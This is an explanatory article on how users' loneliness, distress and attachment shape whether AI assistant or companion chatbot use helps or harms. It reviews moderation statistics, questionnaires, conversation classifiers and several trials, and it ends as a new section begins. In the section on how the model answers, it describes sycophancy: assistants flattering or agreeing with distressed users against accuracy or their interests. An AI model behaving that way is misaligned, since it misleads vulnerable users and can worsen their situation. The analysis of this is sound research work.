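# How a user's psychological state affects whether AI assistant use helps or harms

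## What does it mean to say that a user's state shapes the outcome?

General-purpose AI assistants, such as OpenAI's ChatGPT, answer questions, draft text, help with work and hold conversations about almost anything. Companies design companion chatbots, such as Replika, for friendship, romance or role-play. Psychologists and computer scientists have spent several years studying how both affect their users, and the effects differ a good deal from person to person.

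Suppose two people each spend half an hour an evening with the same assistant. Ana, who is new to her city, uses it to plan her weeks and to rehearse a phone call that makes her nervous, and after two months she sees more people than before. Ben has slept badly since a breakup. He goes over it with the assistant every night, and after two months he has stopped calling his sister. Real users diverge in similar ways. *Chatbot Companionship* (2024), a survey of 404 users of companion chatbots, sorts its respondents into seven profiles and reports that similar patterns of use can go with very different outcomes, depending on the person and their social circumstances.

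People's reports also varied in a randomized trial. Zhao, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *AI Deactivation Reduces Loneliness and Increases Social Interaction*, had 625 regular ChatGPT users give up AI assistants for either two weeks or one day. Loneliness fell slightly more in the two-week group, by about a tenth of a standard deviation (a measure of how widely scores spread). When asked how their social lives had changed, 41.5% of that group's answers described an improvement, 42.3% little or no change, and 8.8% something worse or mixed. This variation is weaker evidence than it looks, because people's social lives go up and down over any two weeks, whether or not they use AI. Saying that a user's state shapes the outcome means that some of the variation comes from the state people were in beforehand, which could happen in several ways.

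### States, traits and outcomes

A state is a passing condition, such as acute distress after bad news. A trait is a lasting disposition, such as a habit of worrying that friends will leave. The phrase "psychological state" loosely covers both.

Loneliness is hard to classify because it can be a temporary state or a lasting trait. *Construction and Validation of a Scale to Measure Loneliness and Isolation* estimates that 15–30% of the population experiences long-term loneliness and 60–80% experiences it occasionally, and notes that the best-known questionnaires do not separate the two. State and trait loneliness overlap only in part. For *Sustained High‐Loneliness States in Persistent Depressive Disorder* (2026), researchers repeatedly asked people during their daily lives how lonely they felt. Among healthy participants, the average of those answers correlated with trait loneliness at 0.47,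 where 1 would be a perfect match. Among people with long-lasting depression, the correlation was 0.21, too weak to distinguish from chance in a sample of that size. Researchers who measure loneliness only once therefore usually cannot tell whether it is temporary or lasting.

Researchers have also studied distress, psychosis-proneness (a tendency towards unusual beliefs and perceptions that falls short of illness), attachment style (how a person habitually relates to those close to them, for instance anxiously or distantly) and motive (what someone wants from the conversation). In work and study, they more often look at trust in AI and self-confidence (confidence in one's own ability at the task). Some of these change while a person uses AI. *How AI and Human Behaviors Shape Psychosocial Effects of Chatbot Use* (Fang, Liu and colleagues, 2025) reports a four-week trial in which 981 people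 talked to ChatGPT daily. Those who trusted it more were also more emotionally dependent on it, but the researchers measured trust at the end of the four weeks, so either could have led to the other.

Researchers study an equally wide range of outcomes. Wellbeing is how good people feel and how well they think their lives are going. Social contact is time with other people. Emotional dependence means feeling a need for the AI and distress when it is unavailable. Problematic use is use that a person finds hard to control and that interferes with the rest of life. Some researchers study false beliefs, which at the extreme are delusions. Others study the quality of people's judgment, where the main worry is over-reliance, which means accepting an AI's output when it is wrong or when one's own judgment would have been better. *Human–AI Interactions and the Psychological Triad* (Al-Refai, Colunga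 Reyes and colleagues, 2025) cites a survey in which office professionals shifted effort from critical analysis to managing the AI's output, particularly when they had high confidence in the system.

AI use can affect some of these outcomes without affecting others. In the trial by Zhao and colleagues, two weeks without AI lowered loneliness and increased in-person contact but had no detectable effect on people's emotional state or broader psychological wellbeing. The claim that AI helps lonely people is therefore incomplete unless the outcome is specified.

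### Selection, prediction and moderation

A sentence like "lonely people do worse with chatbots" can express any of three claims, and people often offer evidence for one as if it supported another.

It might mean that lonely people use chatbots more, or use them differently. This is selection. Folk and Dunn (2026), in *How Does Turning to AI for Companionship Predict Loneliness and Vice Versa?*, followed more than 2,000 adults in four Western countries for a year and found that people who felt less socially connected went on to increase their social use of chatbots. If that is right, a snapshot of heavy users will contain many lonely people even if chatbots do nothing to anyone. (The same study also found signs of an effect running the other way, from use to loneliness, on a different measure. The researchers call the analysis exploratory and urge caution.)

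Saying that a user's state shapes the outcome might mean only that it predicts the outcome. Lonely people might fare worse with or without a chatbot, since loneliness tends to persist. In the trial by Fang and colleagues, a participant who began one point lonelier than another tended to finish about 0.88 points lonelier. That is a strong prediction, but it doesn't show whether ChatGPT affected loneliness, because the trial had no group that didn't use it. Because the researchers assigned versions of the chatbot at random, the trial could test whether people's starting point changed the effect of one version relative to another, and it did find differences. Among people who were already more dependent on the chatbot after the first week, an emotionally expressive voice led to lower dependence at the end than text did.

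The remaining possibility is that loneliness changes what chatbot use does to a person. This is called moderation, and loneliness would then be a moderator. The terms come from research on medical and psychological treatment. *Mediators and moderators of treatment effects in randomized clinical trials* (Kraemer, Wilson and colleagues, 2002) described moderators as identifying the people and circumstances for which a treatment has different effects. *Methodological criteria for the assessment of moderators in systematic reviews* adopts definitions from the same line of work, in which a mere predictor affects the outcome without changing the treatment's effect. A predictor shows who is likely to need help, but only a moderator gives a reason to advise one person to use an assistant and another to avoid it.

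*The Rise of AI Companions* (2025), a survey of people who chat with invented personas on Character.AI, addresses all three claims. It reports that people with smaller offline social networks were more likely to name companionship as their main use (selection) and had lower wellbeing (prediction). It found no evidence that companionship use changed the link between small networks and low wellbeing (moderation). More than one claim can hold at once. Bengio, Clare and colleagues (2026), in the *International AI Safety Report*, raise the concern that people with existing mental health problems may turn to AI more than others do, and that their symptoms may be more likely to worsen when they use it.

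### The same claims in an equation

A simple regression model, an equation that researchers fit to data, keeps these apart:

Y = a + b(use) + c(state) + d(use × state)

Let Y be a loneliness score, let use be 1 for people who use a chatbot and 0 for those who do not, and let state be 1 for people who were lonely to begin with and 0 for the rest. Then:

- a is the average score of non-users who were not lonely;
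- b is the difference that use makes among people who were not lonely;
- c is the gap between lonely and other people among non-users, which is prediction;
- d is the amount by which the difference that use makes is larger or smaller for lonely people, which is moderation.

For lonely people, the difference in outcome between using and not using an assistant is b + d. Selection, the association between use and state in the population, has no coefficient in the equation, but it biases the estimated effect of use when someone leaves state out.

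In a hypothetical group of 1,000 people, half are lonely, with a loneliness score of 3.0, and half are not, with a score of 2.0. Suppose 60% of the lonely people and 20% of the others use a chatbot.

| | Lonely | Not lonely |
|---|---|---|
| Users | 300 | 100 |
| Non-users | 200 | 400 |
| Score without the chatbot | 3.0 | 2.0 |
| Score with it, if it has no effect | 3.0 | 2.0 |
| Score with it, if the effect depends on state | 2.7 | 2.1 |

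If a chatbot has no effect, b and d are both zero. Users then have an average loneliness score of (300 × 3.0 + 100 × 2.0) / 400 = 2.75, and non-users average (200 × 3.0 + 400 × 2.0) / 600 = 2.33. Users are 0.42 points lonelier, entirely because of selection.

Now suppose that using the chatbot lowers the lonely group's loneliness score by 0.3 and raises the other group's by 0.1. In the equation, b is +0.1 and d is −0.4. Each group is half the population, so the average effect is −0.1. Someone who saw only this small average benefit might recommend the chatbot to everybody, including the half it makes lonelier. Simply comparing users with non-users is misleading in a different way. Users now average 2.55, still above the non-users' 2.33, so the chatbot appears to make people lonelier even though it makes them less lonely on average.

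Random assignment fixes part of this. If a coin toss decides who uses the chatbot, both groups contain about the same share of lonely people, and the comparison between them comes out near −0.1. A researcher has to split the sample by state to find the −0.3 and the +0.1, which requires a larger study. If the two halves are equal in size, the margin of error on the difference between their effects is twice the margin on the average effect, so the same precision takes four times as many participants. Many AI studies have a few hundred participants, so a finding of no moderation often rules out very little. If a study does find moderation, the textbook chapter *Moderators and mediators of intervention effects* advises waiting for a replication, because such analyses are usually exploratory.

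Chen, Yang and Chang (2026), in *Companionship-oriented conversational AI use and loneliness among community-dwelling older adults*, fitted this equation to real data, with added terms for age, income, health, recent bereavement and the like. They surveyed 427 people aged 60 or over in Guangzhou. Y was loneliness on a scale from 3 to 9, and state was human connectedness, a 30-point score for contact with family and friends, which they counted in steps of five from the sample average. The coefficient b was −1.175: at average connectedness, people who used AI for company scored 1.175 points lower on loneliness than people who did not. The coefficient c was −0.824, so among non-users each step up in connectedness went with that much less loneliness. And d was +0.587, which means that the gap between users and non-users shrank as connectedness rose, from −1.61 points at a connectedness score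 of 12 to −0.67 at a score of 20. (A positive d is easy to misread. It does not mean that having friends made anyone lonelier.)

We would expect this pattern if AI companionship helped isolated people most, but a single survey cannot establish that it does. A third of the users had few human contacts, compared with 17% of non-users, and users were also better educated and more confident with smartphones. The equation can adjust for these differences because the survey measured them, but it cannot adjust for how lonely people were before they started using AI, because the survey did not record that. Chen and colleagues note that the scale may also explain the pattern, since well-connected people were not very lonely to begin with and their scores left less room for a difference between users and non-users.

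### Mediators

Moderators concern who is affected, while a mediator is a step through which one thing affects another. Guingrich and Graziano (2025), in *A Longitudinal Randomized Control Study of Companion Chatbot Use*, assigned 183 people either to chat with Replika or to play word games for at least ten minutes a day over three weeks. On average, the chatbot made no significant difference to people's social health. Within the Replika group, however, people who began with a stronger wish for company and support tended to see the chatbot as more humanlike, and people who saw it as more humanlike reported a greater impact on their relationships. Humanizing the chatbot is the proposed mediator between the wish to connect and the social impact.

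Randomization supports chains like this one less than it might seem to. The study randomly assigned who used Replika but not who humanized it, so some other trait could explain both the humanizing and the reported impact. The impact score also counted helpful and harmful effects alike, so it shows that some people felt more affected, but not whether they were better or worse off.

### How the model comes to answer as it does

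Because an assistant's answers depend on what users write, its users do not all receive the same treatment. Treatment research usually assumes that everyone in a group does.

A model's reply has four main sources. Developers first train the model on enormous quantities of text, from which it learns the patterns of language and a wide range of information. As Bengio and colleagues describe, they then refine it in further rounds of training. One of these, preference training, adjusts the model to produce the kind of answers that people, or models of people's preferences, rate highly. The company behind a product adds a system prompt, which gives the model standing instructions before the user writes anything and may set its tone, role and limits. The fourth source is the conversation so far, every word of which can influence the next reply. *Human-like conversational agents as social partners*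 (Li, Geng and colleagues, 2026) adds the product's memory, which can carry material over from earlier sessions. A user's state reaches the model mostly through the conversation and the memory, in what the person says, how they say it and what they leave out.

For users in a bad state, sycophancy matters more than any other tendency in the replies. A sycophantic model agrees with or flatters the user at the expense of accuracy or of the user's own interests, and preference training can encourage this. *The Social Sycophancy Scale* (2026) recounts that earlier tests looked mainly for models giving in on facts, for example by dropping a correct answer when the user objects. Newer tests also count excessive validation of the user's feelings, conduct and self-image. Some agreement is deserved, so *From Preference Data to Personalization* (2026) labels whether each of a user's claims is valid,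 to separate deserved agreement from agreement where the user needed correcting.

Suppose the assistant that Ana and Ben share is somewhat sycophantic. It agrees with Ana when she writes that her phone call will probably go fine, and with Ben when he writes that his sister has never really cared about him. Even if both would react identically to any given answer, they get different answers, so d in the equation is no longer zero.

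## How are users' states and outcomes measured?

To estimate any coefficient in that equation, researchers must measure people's states and their later outcomes. They usually measure both with self-report questionnaires, which psychologists often developed for other purposes. Companies that run assistants can also search conversations for signs of loneliness or dependence, and they now use language models to do this on a very large scale.

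### Questionnaires

On the eight-item UCLA loneliness scale, people rate how often statements such as "I feel left out" apply to them, from 1 (never) to 4 (often). Two statements are positive, for example "I am an outgoing person". Researchers reverse those answers, turning a 4 into a 1, and average all eight. Someone who answers "sometimes" (3) to every statement scores 2.75, because six answers stay at 3 and two become 2.

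People can feel lonely in company, so Fang and colleagues measured social contact separately in their four-week trial. They also measured emotional dependence and problematic use. These were the trial's four main outcomes:

| Outcome | Example of an item | Answers | Average at first measurement |
|---|---|---|---|
| Loneliness (8 items) | "There is no one I can turn to" | 1 (never) to 4 (often) | 2.22 |
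| Social contact (6 items) | Number of relatives seen or heard from in the past week | 0 (none) to 5 (nine or more) | 3.23 |
| Emotional dependence (5 items) | "I think I am emotionally dependent on the chatbot" | 1 (disagree) to 5 (agree) | 1.45 |
| Problematic use (11 items) | "I progressively spend more time on the chatbot" | 1 (disagree) to 5 (agree) | 1.20 |

Fang and colleagues adapted the dependence items from a questionnaire about dependence on other people, replacing the person with the chatbot. Some items suit a chatbot less well than others. For example, it is hard to know how people interpret a statement about how they feel when the chatbot "distances itself" from them. People also can't sensibly answer such items before using the chatbot, so the researchers first measured dependence after a week. By then, the version of ChatGPT that each person had received could already have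 affected their answers.

Attachment questionnaires measure a trait by asking people how much they agree with statements about close relationships, such as "I worry that my partner will leave" or "I find it hard to depend on anyone." Most versions give separate scores for anxiety about abandonment and discomfort with closeness. Fang and colleagues used the Adult Attachment Scale and report a single score, which they interpret as a tendency towards attachment to others. People with higher scores finished the trial lonelier than their initial loneliness would predict. This result is hard to interpret because a single score does not distinguish people who fear that others will leave from people who are comfortable relying on them.

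### The dispute over addiction scales

Sen-Chi Yu and colleagues published the 11-item Problematic ChatGPT Use Scale in 2024. In *Early Signals of Problematic AI Use*, Suh, Hadley and Saha (2026) trace the scale back through questionnaires about internet, smartphone and gaming problems to the diagnostic criteria for substance disorders. Most of the items correspond to a sign of addiction. Constant thoughts about the chatbot indicate preoccupation, failed attempts to cut down indicate loss of control, and lost sleep indicates harm to the rest of the user's life. Spending more and more time on the chatbot indicates tolerance, the need for a growing dose.

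Critics object that such scales treat heavy use as an illness. For example, a programmer who keeps finding new uses for an assistant will agree that she spends progressively more time on it, even if nothing is wrong. Ciudad-Fernández and colleagues, in a 2025 critique cited by Suh and colleagues, argue that researchers should not treat intensive ChatGPT use as pathological without clear evidence of impaired control, distress and harm to daily functioning. However, people in Yu's sample with higher scores tended to have more depression and psychological distress, so the scale seems to measure more than frequency of use.

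This reply is only partly convincing. One of the 11 items is about turning to the chatbot to relieve helplessness or anxiety, and people who feel neither have little reason to agree with it, so the item itself produces some of the correlation with distress. In Suh and colleagues' own data, from 114 adults, scores correlated at 0.44 with how often people used AI, so frequency accounted for only about a fifth of the variation. People with higher scores were also somewhat lonelier (a correlation of 0.29). But scores were unrelated to whether people reported a mental health condition, although a single survey question is a crude measure of that. The scale probably measures something besides frequency, but a high score is a poor substitute for a diagnosis.

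*Development of the GAI Dependence Scale* raises a different concern, that dependence on generative AI may mainly harm critical thinking, creativity and decision-making. A scale modelled on gaming addiction could easily miss such harm.

Researchers also keep altering the scales. Suh and colleagues dropped two of Yu's items, added one of their own, and used five answer options instead of the original four. They warn against comparing their scores directly with Yu's or applying a published cutoff to them.

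### Floor effects and regression to the mean

Most people score close to the minimum on these scales, which statisticians call a floor effect. Totals on Yu's original scale range from 11 to 44, and half of the original sample scored 13 or less. In Suh and colleagues' sample of 114 people, 78% averaged below 2 on a scale from 1 to 5, and seven people averaged above the midpoint.

A study can miss a benefit when participants start with the lowest possible score, because their scores cannot fall. This floor effect can also produce false moderation, which Chen and colleagues said might have happened in their survey. It may also explain why the expressive voice in Fang and colleagues' trial lowered dependence especially among people who were already more dependent, since perhaps only their scores had room to fall. Suh and colleagues checked their results by replacing scores with ranks, which reduces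 the influence of a lopsided distribution, and the results held. But reanalysis cannot show what happens to severely affected people when a sample contains almost none.

Comparisons of scores before and after a study run into another problem, regression to the mean. People who score unusually low on one day, partly because of a bad week, tend to score closer to their usual level next time, whatever they do in between. Phang, Lampe and colleagues (2025), in *Investigating Affective Use and Emotional Well-being on ChatGPT*, found a puzzling example in the same trial, which they ran jointly with Fang's group:

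- People who had less social contact at the start used ChatGPT slightly more (a correlation of −0.09).
- People who used it more tended to lose social contact (−0.22).
- Yet people who had less contact at the start tended to gain a little (−0.07 between starting level and change).

Based on the first two correlations, we would expect the least social people to have lost the most contact. They did not, and Phang and colleagues suggest that regression to the mean may explain why. Regression to the mean is one reason researchers often analyze final scores while adjusting for initial ones, instead of subtracting the initial score from the final one.

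### Classifying conversations with a language model

Questionnaires work only if people know how they feel and are willing to report it. So in a second study, which Phang and colleagues report alongside the trial, OpenAI's researchers looked for emotional content in ordinary ChatGPT conversations. They wrote 25 yes-or-no questions about the conversations, called EmoClassifiers, and used a language model to answer them.

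Five of the questions are about broad themes: loneliness, vulnerability, self-esteem, problematic use and dependence. The other 20 are narrower. Twelve are about what the user writes, such as whether the user is seeking emotional support. Six are about what the assistant writes, such as whether it uses a pet name like "honey", and two are about an exchange between them. To save computation, the system asks a narrow question only if the answer to a related broad one was yes. The prompt also includes an instruction to ignore any story the user wants help writing, so that a lonely character isn't counted as a lonely user.

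Long conversations are a problem for this method. When Phang and colleagues classified the trial's conversations message by message, they counted a conversation as positive if any single message was. Suppose that the model wrongly flags 1% of messages, at random. It will then wrongly flag about 10% of conversations with 10 messages and 63% of those with 100. As a check, the researchers calculated the probability that a random sample of K messages would contain at least one flagged message:

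adjusted score = 1 − C(N − m, K) / C(N, K)

Here N is the number of messages, m is the number flagged, and C(N, K) is the number of ways to choose K messages out of N. When K is 10, a conversation with one flagged message out of 40 scores 0.25 instead of 1. This adjustment lowered the heaviest users' scores somewhat, but heavier users still had more emotional conversations.

For the platform study, OpenAI applied the classifiers to over 3 million conversations, without any human reading them. The conversations came from a random sample of people who used ChatGPT's voice mode and from "power users", who had been among the 1,000 heaviest users of voice mode on at least one day. A pop-up survey of both groups received 4,076 responses, 2,333 from the random sample and 1,743 from power users.

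Power users' conversations triggered all the classifiers more often, in some cases more than twice as often. But most power users still rarely or never triggered most of the classifiers. Emotional content appeared regularly only in the top tenth, and for a few people it appeared in more than half of their conversations. An average over all users would hide this group. Over three months, most power users' rates stayed level or fell, while a small group's rose. Phang and colleagues could not tell whether the model or events in those people's lives had caused the rise.

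The classifiers agreed with users' own reports to a limited extent. Phang and colleagues compared the two for about 400 people. Those who agreed that ChatGPT was a friend had more conversations flagged for the broad themes, and more in which they expressed affection or sought support. These are differences between group averages, so they do not show how often a classifier is right about a particular person. Someone can also consider ChatGPT a friend without depending on it.

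The trial allowed a stricter check of the classifiers because its participants had filled in the full questionnaires. Participants who were lonelier at the start had more conversations with emotional content, and those with more social contact had fewer. But Phang and colleagues did not see a similar pattern for initial scores on emotional dependence or problematic use. The classifiers therefore seem to detect loneliness better than dependence, although so few participants scored high on dependence that a link would have been hard to see.

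### Rare conditions and false alarms

OpenAI has used similar methods to estimate how many people show signs of a crisis. Its *Strengthening ChatGPT’s responses in sensitive conversations* (October 2025) reports that about 0.07% of ChatGPT users in a given week (700 per million) show possible signs of psychosis or mania. About 0.15% (1,500 per million) have conversations with explicit indicators of potential suicidal planning or intent, and the same share show potentially heightened emotional attachment to ChatGPT. The groups overlap, so the figures cannot be added together.

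OpenAI describes these as initial estimates that may change materially. In a later post about recognizing context in sensitive conversations, OpenAI says that signs of risk can be subtle, spread across several messages or buried in an ordinary conversation. A count of explicit indicators would miss many of these signs.

False alarms are a bigger problem when a condition is rare. Suppose that 0.15% of users are emotionally reliant on an assistant. A hypothetical classifier has 90% sensitivity, meaning that it flags 90% of the people who are reliant, and 99% specificity, meaning that it correctly passes over 99% of those who are not. Among a million users:

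| | Reliant | Not reliant | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Users | 1,500 | 998,500 | 1,000,000 |
| Flagged | 1,350 | 9,985 | 11,335 |

Only 1,350 of the 11,335 flagged users, or about 12%, are reliant. The classifier rarely flags a non-reliant user, but there are so many non-reliant users that false alarms outnumber correct flags by about seven to one. For half of the flagged users to be reliant, specificity would have to be about 99.86%.

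This affects research as well as any help a company might offer. If reliant users were one point lonelier than everyone else, the flagged group would be only about 0.12 points lonelier, and researchers could easily miss a real difference.

Counting flagged users would also put prevalence at 1.1% instead of 0.15%. A researcher who knows the classifier's error rates can correct for this, but a small mistake in those rates can greatly distort the result. If the true specificity were 98.9% and the researcher assumed 99%, the corrected estimate would be 0.26%, almost twice the true figure. OpenAI acknowledges the general problem and compares it to testing for a rare disease, but its announcement gives no error rates for its own classifiers, so its percentages are best read as rough orders of magnitude.

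### What different study designs can show

Even perfect measurements would leave open whether AI use affected anyone. That depends on how a study is set up.

| Design | What it can show | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| One-time survey | Which states, uses and outcomes go together | Cannot show which came first |
| Repeated survey | Whether changes in use come before changes in outcome | Some other event may cause both |
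| Conversation data from a platform | How people use an assistant in ordinary life | Little information about the users |
| Random assignment to use | The average effect of the assigned use | Assigned use may differ from chosen use |
| Random assignment to stop | The effect of going without AI on people who already use it | Stopping may not be the reverse of starting |
| Health records | Severe and rare outcomes | AI use appears only if a clinician noted it |
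| Simulated users | How a model's replies vary with the user's apparent state | No real person, so no effect on one |

In a repeated survey, such as Folk and Dunn's year-long panel on loneliness, researchers can use earlier measurements to predict later ones. The standard approach, a cross-lagged panel model, has two equations:

loneliness now = k₁ + s₁(loneliness before) + g₁(use before)

use now = k₂ + s₂(use before) + g₂(loneliness before)

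The k's are constants, and the s's measure how much loneliness and use persist from one survey to the next. A positive g₁ means that, among people who were equally lonely before, those who used AI more were lonelier at the next survey. A positive g₂ means that lonelier people used AI more at the next survey, which is a selection effect.

Even a long study leaves the order of events uncertain if it lacks an earlier measurement of the outcome. Suh and colleagues measured people's motives for using AI a year before they measured problematic use, but they have no earlier score for problematic use, so some participants may already have had the problem when their motives were measured.

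These equations also mix differences between people with changes within a person. For example, one woman might always use AI for about 10 minutes a day and usually score 2 on loneliness, while another always uses it for an hour and usually scores 3. Their scores vary a little from survey to survey, but AI has no effect on either woman. Because one earlier score is an imperfect guide to someone's usual loneliness, the amount of use helps predict the next score. In a sample of such people, g₁ therefore comes out positive.

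To avoid this, researchers can replace each measurement with its distance from that person's own average:

loneliness now − own average = s₁(loneliness before − own average) + g₁(use before − own average)

They change the equation for use in the same way. Now g₁ measures whether someone who uses AI more than she usually does is lonelier than she usually is at the next survey. Stable differences between people, such as upbringing or a lasting habit of worrying, no longer affect g₁, but events still can. For example, a breakup in March can increase a person's AI use that month and her loneliness in April, even if neither affects the other. Surveys several months apart will also miss an effect that fades within a week.

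Random assignment also balances events like breakups across the groups. Findings about ChatGPT's voice mode differed with and without it. In a preliminary analysis of nearly 400,000 ordinary conversations, Phang and colleagues found that most of their classifiers for emotional cues were triggered three to ten times as often in voice as in text. In their trial, which randomly assigned people to use voice or text, they found no clear sign that voice made conversations more emotional. People who want an emotional conversation apparently tend to choose voice.

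However, Fang and colleagues did not randomize how long people talked to the chatbot. Those who talked longer were lonelier at the end, which could be because talking longer made them lonelier or because people who were getting lonelier talked more. Dropout can also undo some of the benefit of randomization. Of the 2,539 people who enrolled, 981 completed the study, and if people whom the chatbot upset were more likely to leave, the results understate the harm. The use was also rather artificial, because researchers required five minutes a day and people averaged 5.3.

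Zhao and colleagues asked existing users to stop using an assistant for two weeks, which avoids imposing AI on people who would not have chosen it. But some of what people feel during those two weeks may come from breaking a habit, and researchers could not infer from those feelings how the assistant had affected them before.

Trials are poorly suited to studying rare crises. OpenAI estimates that 0.07% of users show signs of psychosis or mania in a given week, so a trial with 1,000 typical users would include, on average, fewer than one such person that week. Health records can cover far more people and contain clinicians' diagnoses, but clinicians may not ask about AI, and they are more likely to ask when they suspect it played a part. Researchers can also use a model or a script to simulate a user in crisis, which puts no one at risk and lets them vary the user's apparent state while keeping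 the request the same. This isolates the effect of the user's state on the assistant's reply, if the simulated user writes much as a real person in that state would.

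## Does talking to AI help or harm lonely people?

People tend to feel less lonely right after talking to a warm, attentive chatbot. Researchers who follow people for weeks or months mostly find no lasting benefit, and some find signs of harm. Yet surveys in Japan and China suggest AI companionship works best for lonely or isolated people. These findings conflict less than they seem to, because the studies varied in length, compared chatbots with different things and recruited very different people.

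Most of the evidence comes from companion chatbots, or from general-purpose models that researchers instructed to behave like companions. It also matters for ordinary assistants, since people use those for company. *AI Companions* (Linthicum, 2026) describes companionship as "a mode of use, not only a product category".

### Relief after a conversation

De Freitas, Uguralp and colleagues (2024), in *AI Companions Reduce Loneliness*, ran a series of experiments with Jessie, a chatbot they built on OpenAI's models. In one, people recruited online spent 15 minutes either talking to Jessie, talking to a stranger, using YouTube or doing nothing. Some of those who talked to Jessie believed it was human. Everyone rated their loneliness on a 100-point scale before and after.

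| Activity | People | Before | After | Effect size |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Talking to a chatbot | 54 | 33.5 | 26.8 | 0.25 |
| Talking to a chatbot they took for a human | 32 | 42.7 | 32.8 | 0.30 |
| Talking to a human stranger | 46 | 38.4 | 31.3 | 0.24 |
| Using YouTube | 37 | 31.9 | 28.8 | 0.11 |
| Doing nothing | 58 | 41.2 | 46.1 | −0.15 |

The effect size is the drop in loneliness in standard deviations. The chatbot reduced loneliness about as much as the stranger did. The estimate of the gap between the chatbot and YouTube is imprecise because the groups are small. The researchers excluded about half of the 601 recruits for failing a comprehension check, although the results held when those people were included.

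In a second experiment, 314 people talked to Jessie for 15 minutes a day for a week, while 362 others only answered the loneliness questions. Loneliness averaged 36.6 before the conversations and 30.7 after them, and it fell during the conversation on all seven days.

There is little sign that the relief lasted until the next day. If it had, chatbot users should have started each new conversation less lonely than people who had no chatbot. But their loneliness before conversations averaged 36.6, similar to the control group's scores of 37.1 on the second day, 35.0 on the third and 33.1 on the fifth. The control group's loneliness also fell, which De Freitas and colleagues suggest may be because the daily questions felt caring. In a later review, *AI Companions as Hyper Attachment and Caregiving Targets* (2026), De Freitas describes the relief as acute rather than durable and acknowledges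 that the benefits do not accumulate across sessions.

The researchers also tested why the chatbot helped. They gave 1,381 people one of three versions of the same model: the caring companion, a formal assistant that could discuss anything but offered no emotional responses, or an assistant that could only do arithmetic, unit conversion and grammar. Afterwards, people rated how heard they felt, meaning how much they felt that what they said was received with attention, empathy and respect.

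| Version | Drop in loneliness | Feeling heard (out of 100) |
|---|---|---|
| Caring companion | 8.7 | 71 |
| Formal assistant | 2.1 | 25 |
| Limited assistant | −0.5 | 12 |

In a mediation analysis, feeling heard accounted for about 6.1 points of the 6.6-point difference between the companion and the formal assistant. This is weaker evidence than the randomized comparison because the researchers measured feeling heard at the same time as the final loneliness score. People who felt better for some other reason may have rated the chatbot as a better listener. The formal assistant was unusually cold, so the 2.1 points may understate the effect of a friendlier general-purpose assistant.

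In all these experiments, asking people about loneliness beforehand might have prompted them to report an improvement. In a final experiment with 713 people, the researchers asked only afterwards. Those who had talked to the companion scored 25.6 for loneliness, compared with 36.9 for those who had used the limited assistant.

The relief therefore seems real. But the researchers did not recruit people for being lonely, and most participants started in the lower half of the loneliness scale. So the experiments are better evidence about occasional loneliness than about loneliness that lasts for years.

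### Two weeks with a chatbot, a stranger or a journal

In *Is a random human peer better than a highly supportive chatbot...?* (2026), Ruo-Ning Li, Elizabeth Dunn and colleagues tested whether daily conversations reduce loneliness over time. According to UBC Psychology's *Texting with a stranger beats a chatbot at easing loneliness*, they randomly assigned 296 first-semester university students to one of three daily tasks for two weeks. Some students texted a first-year student they didn't know. Others chatted with Sam, a chatbot instructed to listen, validate feelings and check in like a caring friend. The rest wrote a one-sentence journal entry.

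On day 15, only the students who had texted another student were less lonely than at the start. Their loneliness had fallen by about nine percent, according to 404 Media's *Texting a Random Stranger Better for Loneliness Than Talking to a Chatbot*. Students who had talked to the chatbot Sam were about as lonely as those who had kept the journal.

In the short term, students reported less negative mood after chatting with Sam than after journaling, but the trial found no lasting change in loneliness.

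*Texting a stranger works better to fight loneliness* (Petrova, 2026) reports that Sam, the chatbot, expressed more empathy than the human peers did, and that both groups exchanged an average of eight to ten messages a day. The empathy result doesn't fit well with the idea that people become less lonely mainly because they feel heard. Feeling heard might affect how someone feels at the end of a conversation but not how lonely they are two weeks later.

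Li suggests that conversations with Sam lacked the chance to give support. Students expressed much less empathy towards Sam than towards other students, and people may need to feel that they matter to someone. The psychologist Nicholas Epley similarly suggests in Fortune (2026) that talking to a chatbot does not make people feel that another person knows them.

Another, more mundane explanation is that a fellow student can become a friend. A third of the participants in the human group swapped contact details at the end. The trial can't separate these explanations, but another trial could pair students with anonymous people they could never meet. If loneliness still fell, the exchange of support would look more important than the prospect of friendship.

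The trial has several other limitations:

- The paired students met briefly in person before they started texting, which may have given them a head start.
- De Freitas points out that it is unclear whether Sam remembered earlier conversations. A friend who forgets everything overnight would be a poor test of friendship.
- Most of the students were not very lonely to begin with.
- With about 100 students per group, the margin of error on the difference between two groups is roughly 0.28 standard deviations, or somewhat less after adjusting for starting scores. The trial could have missed a small benefit.

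Li and Dunn's team did not find that Sam made anyone lonelier. Dunn notes that students have many chances to meet people, so chatbots might be more valuable to someone who has few, such as an isolated older person.

### A year of surveys

The main evidence that chatbots could make people lonelier over time comes from Folk and Dunn's year-long panel, *How Does Turning to AI for Companionship Predict Loneliness and Vice Versa?* They surveyed people four times, four months apart. Hedrih (2026), in *Turning to chatbots when lonely may exacerbate feelings of loneliness, study finds*, reports that 2,149 people completed at least one survey and 979 completed all four. In each survey, between 26% and 30% of respondents had used a chatbot socially during the previous four months. Social use covered a wide range of activities, including asking for advice on life decisions.

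Folk and Dunn measured loneliness with a single question about emotional isolation and with a broader measure of social connection. For each measure, they tested whether AI use predicted loneliness and whether loneliness predicted AI use.

| Measure | Did loneliness predict more social chatbot use later? | Did social chatbot use predict more loneliness later? |
|---|---|---|
| Emotional isolation (one question) | Yes | Yes |
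| Social connection (broader measure) | Yes | No significant link |

The evidence that lonely people turn to chatbots is thus more consistent than the evidence that chatbots make them lonelier. Dunn offers an explanation for the mismatch in the Association for Psychological Science's *Chatbots Are Like Potato Chips*. She describes social connection as part of a person's stable self-image, which chatbot use would be unlikely to change, and says feelings of isolation shift more easily.

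Measurement error could also explain the result. If the earlier loneliness score is imprecise, AI use can appear to predict later loneliness even if it has no effect, and a score based on a single question is especially imprecise. The broader measure should be less prone to this error, and the apparent harm disappeared when it was used. I don't think the published results settle which explanation is right.

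A major life event could also both reduce social connection and increase chatbot use, so Folk and Dunn asked about breakups, moves and other such changes. A breakup tended to precede lower social connection but not more chatbot use, which makes this explanation less likely. Smaller changes, such as gradually losing touch with a friend, could still have both effects. Folk and Dunn call their analysis exploratory and urge caution.

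De Freitas objects that neither the panel nor the four-week ChatGPT trial had a control group without AI. In the trial, people who chose to talk longer ended up lonelier.

### Companionship and self-disclosure on Character.AI

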